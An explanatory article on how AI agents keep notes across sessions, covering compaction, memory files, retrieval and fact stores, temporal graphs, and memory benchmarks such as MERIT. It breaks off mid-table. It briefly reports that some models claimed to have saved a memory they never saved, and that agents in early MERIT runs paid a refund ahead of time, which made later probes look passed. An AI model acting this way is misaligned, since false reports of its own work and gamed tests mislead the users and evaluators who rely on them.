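# External memory for AI agents and the limits of notes as a substitute for memory

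## What is an agent's external memory, and when would a note count as a commitment?

An AI agent's external memory is text stored outside its language model that the agent can read later. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop so that it can act over many steps. Agents answer mail, write programs and keep calendars, often over days or weeks, but the model itself retains nothing from one day to the next. Developers therefore give agents somewhere to write, such as a scratchpad for the current task, a file that later sessions open, or a database that software searches for the agent. A note is any text stored in one of these places for a later step or session to read.

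Some notes hold information, and others hold rules or plans. People who leave an agent a written plan tend to expect the agent to follow through, as they would expect of a colleague who had made up her mind. A colleague who promises a report for Friday has committed herself to delivering it, but a file containing the same promise may go unopened, or may only remind whoever opens it.

### Why an agent forgets

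A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine how it behaves. Conversations with users normally don't change them. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Externalization in LLM Agents* why developers seldom use the weights to store what an agent learns while working. Correcting a single fact means retraining or editing the model, which risks side effects on its other abilities, and one set of weights has to serve millions of users with different histories.

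Information specific to one user has to reach a model through its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at one time. Instructions, conversation, documents and tool results all take up space in it. Windows have grown from about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a million in some models, but the engineer Osmani points out in *Long-running Agents* that a long job still fills them and that performance declines well before they are full. Models also find material in the middle of a long input less reliably than material at either end.

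A session is one continuous run of the agent. When it ends, the harness discards the context. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in a blog post that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before" (quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*). Zhou and colleagues call this condition "partial amnesia", which is accurate because the agent keeps the knowledge stored in its weights. On Tuesday morning, an office agent still has its general knowledge of supply contracts but has lost the fact that one supplier moved on Monday.

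According to *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026), most memory systems do all their summarising and reorganising in text, which the model must then read again as context. The paper presents an exception, in which a second network turns past sessions into a small set of additional weights for the model. This system still stores past text and searches it when a question comes in.

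Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the ordinary arrangement as a pair of equations, which in simplified form are:

action = π(input, R(memory, input), goals)

next memory = U(memory, input, action, feedback, reward)

Here π is the model with its weights, R is whatever selects the part of memory that the model sees, and U is whatever writes, merges and deletes notes after each step. No term in either equation changes the weights. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) says of its own, similar formula that memory affects behaviour only through what the agent retrieves. A note that R does not select at a given step has no influence on that step.

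Memory requires more than a bigger context window or a better search tool. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from both because it involves deciding what to store, when to revise it, how to settle conflicts and what to delete. In many agents, the model itself makes these decisions.

### Three notes and five steps

Suppose an office agent handles correspondence for a small firm. On Monday it stores three notes:

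- **A fact:** the supplier's new address.
- **A rule:** delete no email until the user confirms.
- **An intention:** send the renewal notice on Friday unless the supplier withdraws.

All three are short pieces of text that could be stored in the same file, but the agent has to use them differently. The fact only has to be available when someone needs an address. The agent has to follow the rule whenever it might delete something, even when nobody is thinking about rules. The intention requires one act on one day, subject to a condition that may change before then. The scheme that Zhou and colleagues use to sort an agent's stored material would put the three in different categories. The address would count as knowledge or as a record about the user's business. The rule would fall under skills, where they place "normative constraints". The intention would fit best under "working context", with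 partial plans and open files, the material that changes fastest.

Any of these notes works only if the agent writes it correctly, the store keeps it, a later session finds it, the model reads it correctly, and the agent acts on it.

Writing a good note is hard because the agent has to decide what is worth remembering "before it knows what's next", as Anthropic says of Claude in introducing an article on agent memory. If Monday's note reads "send renewal Friday" and leaves out the supplier's right to withdraw, the agent can carry out every later step correctly and still get the wrong result. Du warns that one bad write can affect an agent's decisions for many steps, since those decisions shape what it writes next.

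A computer can easily keep a note in a file that nothing changes, but harnesses often shorten a long context by having the model summarise it, and each summary drops details that come up rarely. Du imagines an agent with 50 exchanges a day whose history is summarised three times in a week. A first-day instruction never to call the production database directly could survive the first summary and be gone by the third. The email rule could be lost in the same way, because it appears once and nothing draws attention to it until the day it matters.

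A note can remain in the store and still not be retrieved. Search software usually looks for text similar to the current request, which may bear little resemblance to the note. Du gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" when the answer is in a log from two sessions earlier. In the office, a request to tidy the inbox may not contain the word "delete", so the search could miss a note about deletion. Zhou and colleagues remark that when the search misses the right record, the system behaves as though it had never remembered it.

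An agent can misread a note even when it is in the context window. If it sees two addresses for the supplier, it may use the older one. It may also treat the condition "until the user confirms" as met because the user confirmed something else last month. And an agent can read a note correctly but then not follow it. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a paper on detecting when agents drift from their instructions, argues that four well-known memory systems all assume a model will follow a note once it is in context, and that this assumption fails systematically over long sessions.

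If a note has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent steps, its chance of passing all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A system whose parts all look dependable can therefore fail nearly one time in four. For the note to pass all five steps 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time. The 95% chance per step is made up for illustration, and real failures are often connected. For example, a vaguely worded note is both harder to find and easier to misread.

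A rule is less reliable than the single figure suggests, because the agent writes it once but must find it, read it and act on it each time it applies. With the same made-up numbers and ten independent occasions to delete an email, the agent has about a 19% chance of following the rule correctly on all ten. The true figure should be higher, because real occasions resemble one another and an agent that finds the rule once will probably find it again. An agent may also delete nothing because it had no reason to, rather than because it followed the rule.

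### Cues and commitments

A cue is something that may prompt the right thought or act but does not secure it. A shopping list is a cue. Zhou and colleagues, following the psychologist Donald Norman, describe such a list as turning a problem of recall into one of recognition: the shopper no longer has to bring "milk" to mind, only to see the word and know what to do. That is a real gain, and it depends entirely on the shopper's looking at the list and still meaning to buy what is on it. (Philosophers dispute whether a notebook that its owner always consults could be part of his memory, but even that owner has to open it.)

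The philosopher Michael Bratman bases his account of commitment on intentions for the future. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he describes people as "planning creatures" who settle in advance what they will do. His *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons for planning ahead. People may lack time to deliberate when the moment comes, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

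His example is a flight home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once he intends to take it, he has settled whether to go and must work out how to reach the airport. Together with his other plans, the intention also rules out some options, such as the afternoon limousine, because he is meeting a friend then. If he plans to take a cab at six, then when he sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one. The condition that he sees the time is easy to overlook for a person, who is awake and has a watch, but an agent with no session running on Friday can't notice that the time to act has come.

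An intention of this kind also resists reconsideration. Bratman imagines having chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finding at the door that tickets cost more than he expected. Had he known, he might have chosen the concert. But reopening the question would take time and disrupt other plans, so it can be reasonable to go in anyway. He contrasts this with the view of Donald Davidson, another philosopher of action, that an intention is "like an interim report" on what seems best given present beliefs. Whether or not that describes human intentions, it describes a bare note fairly well. A note written on Monday records what seemed best then, and nothing in its text prevents the agent from reconsidering the whole question in Friday's session.

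An agent should not treat every written plan as a reason in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes Bratman's worry about "bootstrapping": if deciding to do something automatically gave one a reason to do it, a foolish decision could help justify itself. An agent that obeyed its notes merely because they were its own would be open to the same problem, and would have no defence against a plan it had written down badly. Bratman holds that intentions are stable but "not irrevocable".

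How stable, then? The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave an exact answer. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) they define commitment by the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal, and they offer the resulting principles as specifications for artificial agents. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, restate the central definition, that of a persistent goal. An agent x has a persistent goal p, held for a reason q, when x believes that p is not yet true, wants p to become true, and goes on wanting it until x believes one of three things: that p has come true, that p never will, or that q no longer holds. In symbols, lightly tidied:

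PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL[BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), GOAL(x, ◇p)]

BEL and GOAL stand for what x believes and wants, ◇ means "at some time" and □ means "from now on, always". In the renewal example, let p be that the agent has sent the notice, and q that the supplier has not withdrawn. The agent should keep the goal through interruptions, new sessions and a busy Friday, and drop it only once it believes that it has sent the notice, that it can never send it, or that the supplier has withdrawn.

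Every release condition depends on what the agent believes. If an earlier session wrote "renewal sent" when the message had bounced, the definition allows the agent to drop the goal even though the notice was never delivered. The commitment can be no more reliable than the beliefs that end it, and an agent without other memory gets those beliefs largely from notes.

Persistence alone is also not enough to make a note a commitment. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, discusses an objection by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, who argued that Cohen and Levesque's theory would have an agent's persistent goals come about even if the agent never tried to achieve them. Something has to connect keeping a goal with working towards it. Notes especially need this connection, because a file can outlast a human resolution without leading to any action. In Du's equation,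 too, "goals" and "memory" are separate terms, so a written intention remains memory until the model or the harness makes it a goal.

Of the other two notes, the address is not a commitment, though the agent may need it to carry one out. The email rule is a commitment, but of another type. Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, observes that philosophers of action usually tie commitment to intention, while in ethics the word mostly means endorsing a norm. The email rule is a commitment in the ethical sense. The agent never finishes carrying it out. On Monday the agent has deleted nothing and already complies, but the rule must keep constraining it until the user releases it.

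We can ask whether the whole system, meaning the model, notes and harness together, behaves as a committed agent would without deciding whether a language model has intentions in the full human sense. Developers already make a similar distinction between information the model reads and rules the system enforces. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, states that Claude treats memory files as "context, not enforced configuration", so by that description a memory file is a cue. The documentation directs users who want to block an action regardless of what the model decides to a hook, a piece of code that runs before the agent uses a tool.

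Three tests follow for any note that someone hopes will serve as more than a cue.

*Does the note reach the agent?* To reach the agent, a note must be written, kept, found and read. A note of a supplier's address only has to meet this requirement before someone can use it.

*Does it govern action?* Han and colleagues ask whether a memory is merely recalled or causally improves later behaviour. Comparing what the agent does with and without the note can answer this. If nobody asks the office agent to clear the inbox for a week, that week provides no evidence that the email rule works.

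The five steps don't cover whether the agent drops a commitment when it should. An agent could write, keep, find, read and act on its renewal note correctly, and still send the notice on Friday to a supplier that had withdrawn on Thursday. The deletion rule can fail in the same way if the user confirms and the agent still refuses to delete anything.

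## How do scratchpads, memory files and retrieval stores work?

A memory design specifies the two functions in Du's equations, U for writing notes and R for selecting them. The user, the model or ordinary software can do either job. But a user may forget to update a file, a model may choose the wrong things to save, and a search program can only compare texts.

Zhou and colleagues trace the field's progress from early systems that looked up documents and pasted them into the prompt to systems that store notes more selectively in several tiers. According to *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, many individual parts already work in production. The unsolved problems are keeping stored information correct over time, deleting it everywhere on request, and resolving conflicts between notes. Correcting a note is usually harder than adding one because it requires finding every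 copy first.

### Scratchpads and to-do lists

A scratchpad is the simplest of the three. The model writes a note during a task, the harness adds it to the context, and the model sees it at every later step without having to search for it. A to-do list works the same way. The model writes the list at the start of a job and rewrites it with an item ticked off each time it finishes one. Unless the harness removes the earlier version, both lists stay in the context, and the model has to treat the later one as current.

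Some harnesses remove old material from the prompt before it reaches the model. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes one rule that clears the results of old tool calls and another that clears old "thinking" blocks, the text in which Claude reasons before it answers. Suppose the office agent looks up the supplier's contract early in a long job and works out the notice period in its thinking. Fifty steps later it may have neither the contract nor the calculation, unless it saved the answer somewhere these rules don't clear.

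The list is lost when the session ends, so developers move it into a file. For software projects, Anthropic's *Memory tool* recommends that Claude use the first session to create a progress log, a checklist of features and a pointer to any start-up script. In each later session, Claude reads these files first and updates the log before the session ends. It should tick a feature only after testing it end to end, because in the next session it will assume that a ticked feature works. Under the same rule, the office agent would not record a bounced renewal notice as sent.

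A progress log differs from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a run's state that lets software resume after a crash or a pause for approval. LangGraph, a library for building agents, keeps checkpoints separate from its store of facts and preferences, and AAIF thinks this is sensible. A pending approval matters only until its run ends, but a user's preference may matter for years.

### Compaction by self-summary

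Compaction keeps a session going when its context is nearly full. When the token count passes a threshold, software prompts the model to summarise the conversation. The summary replaces the older messages and loads in full at every later step. The original messages may still exist in a log, but they are no longer in the model's context.

Anthropic's *Compaction*, which documents a version of the feature from early 2026, gives a default threshold of 150,000 tokens and prints the default prompt. The prompt instructs Claude to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but doesn't mention standing instructions from the user. An instruction such as "delete no email until the user confirms" therefore enters the summary only if Claude considers it helpful for the current task. Developers can supply their own prompt, but it replaces the default completely, so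 a careless one could make Claude more likely to omit such instructions.

The current version gives developers more control. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that they can choose when an application requests a summary, keep the last few turns word for word, and let the application continue working while Claude writes the summary in the background. Keeping recent turns does not protect a rule from the first hour of a conversation. The application can also compact the conversation again later, which causes the cumulative loss that Du warned of.

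OpenAI also offers compaction, but it produces an encrypted item that OpenAI describes as opaque and not meant for people to read, so a user can't check whether the email rule is still there. What the item preserves can also depend on how compaction started. If a developer adds a tool mid-conversation, compaction that starts automatically at the threshold saves the tool's description, but compaction that the developer triggers manually does not.

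Some harnesses let the agent save notes before its context is compacted. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) software for testing models, compacts by default when the context is 90% full. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes a setting that warns the model to save content beforehand if it has a memory tool. OpenClaw, an agent, can prompt the model in the same way, according to AAIF. When warned, the model still has to pick out the details that a later step will need.

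### Files that people write

A memory file is kept outside the conversation, so it can outlast both compaction and the session. In Claude Code, people write the files called CLAUDE.md, and Claude keeps separate notes of its own.

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes how the first kind loads. At launch, Claude Code reads the CLAUDE.md file in the current folder and those in every folder above it. It joins them from the most general to the most specific and places the text in the context as a user message. It loads CLAUDE.md files in subfolders only when Claude reads something there. A user can also tie a rule to a file pattern, so that Claude Code loads it only when Claude works with a matching file. This saves space, but loading then depends on how Claude accesses the files. If a user tied the email rule to a folder of saved messages, an agent that emptied the folder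 with a single command, without opening any message, might never load the rule.

Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md file of up to 4 MiB in full, but Anthropic advises keeping it under 200 lines because Claude follows longer files less closely. Anthropic also warns that when two rules contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. An outdated rule stays in the file until a person, or an agent asked to edit the file, removes it.

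AGENTS.md is an open format for the same purpose, used by more than 60,000 open-source projects. The file is written in Markdown, a simple way of formatting plain text, and has no required fields. A large project can contain many of these files, and OpenAI's main code repository had 88 at one count. When they conflict, the agent follows the one closest to the file it is editing, but anything the user says in the chat overrides them all. Claude Code, by contrast, loads CLAUDE.md files from several levels together and leaves Claude to reconcile them. Anthropic says it can also load AGENTS.md files in place of CLAUDE.md.

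After compaction, Claude Code re-reads the main CLAUDE.md from disk, so its wording returns intact. Rules tied to a file pattern, and CLAUDE.md files in subfolders, are folded into the summary, and their full text returns only when Claude next touches a matching file. Claude Code also re-reads up to five files that Claude used in the session, choosing the most recently modified, but restores only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens. An instruction that the user typed into the chat isn't stored in a file that Claude Code can reload, so it survives only as far as the summary includes it.

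### Files that the agent writes

In Claude Code's automatic notes feature, which Anthropic calls auto memory, Claude decides as it works what would be useful to save for future conversations. It may save the user's role and preferences, corrections, deadlines and decisions, or pointers to information kept elsewhere. Each memory gets its own file and one line in an index called MEMORY.md.

At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25KB of the index, whichever comes first. The other files stay on disk until Claude opens them. Claude will therefore see the new address only if the index line for its file falls within the limit and gives Claude a reason to open the file. "Supplier moved on Monday" would probably work better than "supplier details". If Claude writes past the limit, the write succeeds, but Claude Code returns an error with an instruction to shorten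 the index. If Claude doesn't shorten it, the next session will start without anything past the limit.

The notes stay until Claude or the user edits or deletes them. Claude Code stamps many of them with the time of the last write to indicate how current they are. The stamp applies to the whole file, so correcting a spelling mistake could make a year-old address look recent. Copies can also accumulate. The blog post *Your AI assistant’s memory should belong to you* describes a search of one computer that found 35 such files in six directories, some of them duplicates and others little more than pointers to rules kept elsewhere. One user's computer is weak evidence about anyone else's, but every duplicate is another place where an old address can remain after someone corrects it in one file.

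Anthropic's memory tool offers something similar to developers who build their own agents. Claude can issue commands to view, create, edit, rename or delete files, and the developer's application carries them out on its own storage. In MemGPT (2023), an early system of this type, the model itself moved text between its context and outside storage, much as an operating system moves data between main memory and disk.

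The interface adds an instruction telling Claude to view its memory directory before doing anything else, and to assume that its context might vanish at any moment. This makes Claude likely to check the directory, but not to read every file in it. In Anthropic's example, Claude first receives a list of file names and sizes, then opens the files that seem relevant, so it chooses largely by name. If the email rule is in a file called "misc_notes", Claude has little reason to open it when the user asks for a tidy inbox.

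Claude can correct a note with the replace command, which works only if the old text appears word for word and exactly once in the file. This prevents Claude from changing the wrong passage, but it leaves any copy of the address in another file unchanged. The create command is riskier because it may overwrite an existing file of the same name, as Claude's own description of the tool says. Anthropic recommends that applications return an error instead but also accepts overwriting, so the same request could erase Monday's note in some products but not in others.

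Anthropic suggests periodically deleting memory files that haven't been accessed for a long time. This works better for notes that record facts than for notes about plans for later. A note about a contract due for renewal in eleven months could go unread for most of a year and still be the most important file in the directory.

### A small memory with a frozen copy

Hermes Agent, from the AI developer Nous Research, keeps its memory files short and loads them in full. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* describes two files, one of up to 2,200 characters for the agent's own notes and one of up to 1,375 characters for a profile of the user. Together they come to about 1,300 tokens. Hermes copies both into the system prompt, the instructions at the head of the context, when a session starts, so the model doesn't have to choose a file or run a search.

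The copy of the notes in the prompt then stays frozen until the next session. This saves money, because a model provider can reuse its earlier computation on an opening stretch of text as long as the text doesn't change. If a supplier moves at noon and the agent corrects its note of the address, the file on disk is right immediately, but the prompt still contains the old address. To use the new one, the model has to follow a correction somewhere in the conversation over an entry in its standing memory. On messaging services such as Telegram, one chat can run as a single session for weeks, so Nous Research advises users to start a new session when a task ends or a day begins.

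When a new entry would exceed the limit, Hermes refuses it and returns the current entries with the number of characters to free. The agent must then choose what to shorten or remove, and make that change and add the new entry in one batch. Hermes itself drops nothing, so no entry is lost silently when a new one is written. However, the agent may cut a rule that still applies because it has not come up for a month.

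The documentation describes two problems that arose with real models. Hermes once had a "replace" action that overwrote a whole entry. Models used it to change a single phrase and deleted the other facts in the entry, so the developers replaced it with a "patch" action that changes only the specified words. The second problem is also the most common complaint: the agent promised to remember something and then forgot it. In most cases, according to Nous Research, the model wrote a sentence such as "Done, I'll remember that" but never called the memory tool. Small models, with fewer than roughly 30 billion weights, do this often. Users can only tell whether the note was saved by opening the file.

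Hermes can also save notes without being asked, in a review that runs after a turn. Users can require approval for every write.

### Retrieval stores and similarity search

A retrieval store uses search software to choose which notes to place in the context. This helps with large collections, because a few hundred notes will not fit in 2,200 characters and a list of thousands of file names would fill much of a context window. When a note arrives, a neural network called an embedding model converts it into a list of numbers, or vector, which the store keeps along with the text. When a request comes in, the software converts it in the same way, compares the result with every stored vector and places the few best matches in the context. Adding a note normally doesn't overwrite any of the old ones.

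A common measure of the match is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the query's vector and d is the stored note's vector. The numerator multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. Vectors pointing the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. The score depends only on the vectors' directions, so doubling every number in a vector doesn't change it.

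Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the first number measures how much a text is about the supplier's address, and the second how much it is about anything else. When the agent asks for the supplier's address, the query vector is (1, 0). The old note contains the address and little more, so its vector is (4, 1). The new note covers the move, the new address and a change in delivery hours, so its vector is (3, 2).

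old note: (1×4 + 0×1) / (1 × √(4² + 1²)) = 4/√17 ≈ 0.97

new note: (1×3 + 0×2) / (1 × √(3² + 2²)) = 3/√13 ≈ 0.83

The outdated note ranks first. If the software returns only that note, the agent will send the renewal notice to an empty building. If it returns both, the model has to work out which is current. These vectors are invented, and the new note could rank first if it were worded differently, but the formula has no term for whether a statement is still true.

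A developer could add a bonus for recency. If the new note gets a bonus of w and the old one gets none, any w above about 0.14 reverses their order. But the same bonus would also lift a guess the agent wrote this morning above a decision the owner approved last month, which AAIF warns against. AAIF suggests storing each note's source, date and status so that the software can exclude obsolete notes from the results, though somebody then has to update the status when the supplier moves.

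Similarity search also works poorly on exact strings such as file names, version numbers and error codes, and keyword search is often better for these. Hermes stores its past conversations in full and searches them by keyword, so the agent does not need to know in advance what to save. The search returns the original messages rather than a summary. But the agent has to think of searching, and it has no particular reason to look for a rule about deletion if it has forgotten that the rule exists.

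### Fact stores that update on write

A fact store is designed to resolve the conflict before anyone searches. During a conversation, a model extracts short statements that seem worth keeping, and the system compares them with those already stored. LangMem, for example, can then create, update, merge or delete entries. Mem0 (2025) helped to establish this design. In the office example, Monday's conversation would yield "the supplier's address is 40 Dock Street", which would replace the old address, so Friday's search would find only the new one.

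Extraction can introduce errors before anything reaches the store. AAIF gives the example of a user who chooses Python for one prototype, which a system might record as a lasting preference. Extraction can also drop conditions, such as the supplier's right to withdraw, because a fact is shorter and tidier without them.

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the design helps with information that changes but loses specific details. On questions about information that had changed, Mem0 scored 59%, the best of eight methods, while the same model reading the entire conversation history scored 50%. On questions about specific details, Mem0 scored 62% and the full history 83%. Each category had only 40 questions on average, so the first gap could be due to chance, but the second is less likely to be.

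An update can also fail because the correction is too similar to the original note. AAIF reports that the developers of MemClaw, a shared-memory service, tested it and found that its duplicate check could reject a contradictory note before the note reached the part of the system that handles contradictions. Such a check might, for example, reject a corrected address that differs from the original only in its house number.

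### Temporal graphs

Overwriting also destroys history. If a store holds only the supplier's current address, the firm can't use it to find out where it sent March's invoice or to restore the old address after a mistaken update. A temporal graph keeps both addresses and records when each applied. It stores people, firms and places as nodes in a network, and the relationships between them as links with dates and sources. When the supplier moves, the software adds a link to Dock Street that starts on Monday and marks the old link as ended.

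Graphiti, a widely known example, comes from Zep (2025), a memory service for agents built around this kind of graph. Writing to such a graph requires more judgements than writing a line of text, because the software has to recognise that two names refer to the same supplier, extract the right relationship and assign the right dates. In January 2026, a user reported that Graphiti keeps old versions of relationships but can overwrite the properties of a node. If so, the old address may be lost if the system stored it as a property of the supplier rather than as a link to a place.

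AAIF recommends temporal graphs mainly for applications that need the history itself. They help less with the other two notes in the office. A link in the graph can record that the renewal is due on Friday, but it doesn't start a session.

### Agents that organise their own files

The designs described so far fix the form of a note in advance, as an entry, a vector or a link. A-MEM (2025) relaxed this constraint by having the model write notes with descriptive labels and revise the connections between them as new notes arrived. SOMEM (Fu et al.) goes further by having the model determine what the documents are about and how to arrange them.

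SOMEM first archives every interaction word for word in Source records, which the model may not change. The model then writes Topic documents in Markdown, and can split a topic, merge two or rewrite a paragraph. It gives each statement a date and links to the Source records that support it. It promotes lasting preferences and standing requirements to a short file called Core. Ordinary software checks each set of edits and rejects the whole set if the model has altered a Source record or left a broken link. After accepting a set, the software builds three views from the Topic documents: a graph of their links, a timeline, and a list of the newest paragraphs.

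When a question arrives, the model receives Core, the newest paragraphs and a list of files. It can then search by keyword or similarity, open documents and follow links back to the original words. If the model had promoted the email rule to Core, the rule would load every time. The address is less certain to load, because the list of newest paragraphs is based on when the model created each one, so a correction inside an old paragraph would presumably not appear there. The software checks that a link leads to a real record, but not whether the record supports the statement.

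SOMEM had the highest overall score on all three tests of memory for long conversations, with 89% on one of them against 86% for the next-best system. When Fu and colleagues cut off access to parts of the memory, losing the Source records hurt performance more than losing the Topic documents. The model's own organisation helped, but it worked best when the original words were also available. Most of the questions test whether an agent can answer correctly about the past, which is quite different from testing whether it would refrain from deleting an email.

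### Where a note can fail

The table compares the designs at each of the five steps a note has to pass. Memory software can influence the first four. In every design, the fifth depends on what the model does with the text it receives.

| Design | Write | Keep | Find | Read | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad or to-do list | Model omits a step | Harness clears it, or the session ends | No search needed | Old and new lists sit side by side | Model ticks an item before finishing it |
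| Compaction | Summary omits a rule or condition | A second summary shortens the first | No search needed | Paraphrase changes the meaning | Model follows "next steps" that lack the user's condition |
| CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md | User gives the rule only in chat | Old rules stay until someone removes them | Rule for a subfolder doesn't load | Two files contradict each other | Model follows a long file less closely |
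| Claude Code's automatic notes | Claude doesn't think the fact worth saving | Duplicates drift apart | Index line lies past the limit, or Claude leaves the file unopened | New timestamp makes an old fact look current | Claude applies a one-off correction too widely |
| Anthropic's memory tool | Claude records too little before an interruption | An overwrite or a clean-up of unread files erases it | File name gives no hint of the contents | Claude sees only part of a long file | Claude reads the rule but doesn't apply it |
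| Hermes Agent | Model claims a save it never made | Agent drops it to make room | New note is missing from the prompt until the next session | Frozen entry contradicts a later message | Agent uses the frozen entry |
| Retrieval store | Software splits a rule from its exception | Outdated notes stay beside new ones | Outdated note ranks first | Model can't tell which note is current | Model uses the top result without checking it |
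| Fact store | Extraction drops a condition or invents a preference | Wrong update erases a right fact, or a duplicate check blocks a correction | Search misses the entry | Short fact lacks its context | Model carries out an intention without its condition |
| Temporal graph | Software confuses two entities or dates | Update overwrites a node's property | Query asks about the wrong period | Model takes a past relationship for a present one | No session starts on the recorded date |
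| SOMEM | Model misstates what a Source record supports | Rewriting drops a detail from a Topic document | Model leaves a rule out of Core and doesn't search for it | Model relies on the Topic text without checking the Source | Model answers correctly about a rule but doesn't follow it |

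## Do notes improve an agent's work, and does the agent act on what they say?

Developers usually compare memory systems by asking them questions about old conversations. An office agent that correctly answers "What is the supplier's new address?" has written, kept, found and read its note. But it might still not use that address when someone asks it to post a contract, and several studies from 2026 test this directly.

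### What recall tests measure

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a recall test that developers still use widely. Pairs of language models, given invented personalities and timelines of life events, talked to each other over as many as 32 sessions, and people corrected the transcripts. The average conversation has 600 turns and about 16,000 tokens, which many models can now read in one go. The tasks are answering questions, summarising events and continuing conversations that include pictures, but comparisons of memory systems tend to use only the questions. Some questions need a single fact, while others need several facts or an understanding of dates. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), a paper on one memory system, follows the usual practice of leaving out the adversarial questions and uses the other 1,540 of the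 1,986.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made the test longer and closer to how people use an assistant. Each of its 500 questions comes with a chat history of about 115,000 tokens, or 1.5 million in a longer version. The user reveals many of the relevant facts in passing, for example by asking for help with car insurance after buying a car. The questions test whether a system can recall a detail, combine details from several sessions, reason about dates, detect that a fact has changed, and say it doesn't know when the history lacks the answer.

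GPT-4o answered 87% of the LongMemEval questions correctly when it received only the sessions that contained the answer, and 61% when it received the whole history. So about two-thirds of its errors with the whole history came from having to pick out the right material. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that published scores of memory systems on LongMemEval range from 68% to 85%, and points out that every answer is a fact someone stated in the conversation.

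A question also makes the agent's job easier, because it shows that there is something to remember. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) contrasts the question "What messaging platform does the team use?" with an instruction to post an update in the team's channel. The instruction doesn't mention platforms, so the agent has to realise that an earlier conversation matters. The office agent has the same problem when a user asks it to tidy the inbox without mentioning the rule about deletion.

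Rathi and colleagues wrote 600 tasks of the less helpful kind, built around three invented office workers who have each been messaging an agent for years. In one task, the chief executive of a startup is out early and asks for a small latte. The agent should order it from Blue Bottle, because the executive once mentioned going there on early mornings. To make sure that each task depended on memory, the researchers ran it with GPT-5.6-Luna, which had to succeed twice with the relevant messages and fail twice without them.

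The best agent completed 71% of the tasks. It ran GPT-5.6-Luna in the Hermes harness with a memory system from Mem0, the company that Rathi and colleagues work for. The same model completed 66% with Hermes's built-in memory. MiniMax M3 completed 27% with the built-in memory and 48% with Mem0's, so the choice of model made more difference than the choice of memory. Part of GPT-5.6-Luna's advantage comes from the test's design, because the researchers kept only tasks it could complete when given the right messages. This also makes its failures more informative, because the 29% of tasks it failed with Mem0's memory were ones it had completed when the researchers supplied the messages directly.

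Small score differences on the older recall tests may not mean much. Rathi and colleagues cite a Penfield Labs audit of LoCoMo that found wrong answers in the key for 99 of the 1,540 questions. It also found that one automatic grader accepted about 63% of answers that were deliberately wrong but on the right topic.

### MERIT: tasks that nobody can do without memory

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduces MERIT, a test that measures how much memory improves an agent's work and what it costs. The test simulates customer support, IT operations and a personal assistant's job. In each, the agent uses tools to change records in a small database, and software checks whether the agent made the right change.

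The sessions come in groups of four to six about the same people or systems. In a "plant" session, the agent learns a fact that it will need later. For example, a customer agrees to a partial refund of $40 but tells the agent not to pay it yet. In some groups, an "update" session then changes the fact, perhaps raising the refund to $55. In a later "probe" session, the agent gets a request that depends on the fact, such as to pay the agreed refund, but the request doesn't include the amount. Other sessions need no memory and test whether the agent can do the job at all.

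Two safeguards stop an agent from passing a probe by other means. The leak check confirms that the right value isn't in the probe's instructions or in the database at the start, and that the agent can't work it out with its tools. The second safeguard counts a probe as a success only if the agent makes the required change during the probe session. Mishra and Mishra added it after early runs in which agents paid the refund in the plant session, which made the later probe look successful before it started.

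Mishra and Mishra compared an agent that had no memory with agents that had one of five kinds:

- the full transcripts of earlier sessions
- a retrieval store that searches by similarity
- a summary that a model rewrites after each session
- a fact store that overwrites old values
- a hybrid of the fact store and the retrieval store

The researchers tested their own versions of common designs rather than commercial products. They scored 23,440 sessions. The first 9,940 were a pilot using GPT-4.1 mini, and the rest used GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

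In the pilot, agents without memory completed none of the tasks that depended on an earlier session, but they completed 83% to 100% of tasks that needed no memory. When a task depended on one fact that had not changed, agents with memory succeeded 55% to 100% of the time, depending on the design and the kind of work. Tasks that combined several facts could be harder. In customer support, agents with full transcripts completed only 60% of these tasks, even though the transcripts contained all the necessary information.

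The designs differed most on tasks where a fact had changed. The table lists success rates on these tasks for customer support, IT operations and the personal assistant, in that order.

| Memory design | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval store | 0.90 / 0.95 / 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.70 / 0.38 / 0.37 |
| Rewritten summary | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.80 / 1.00 |
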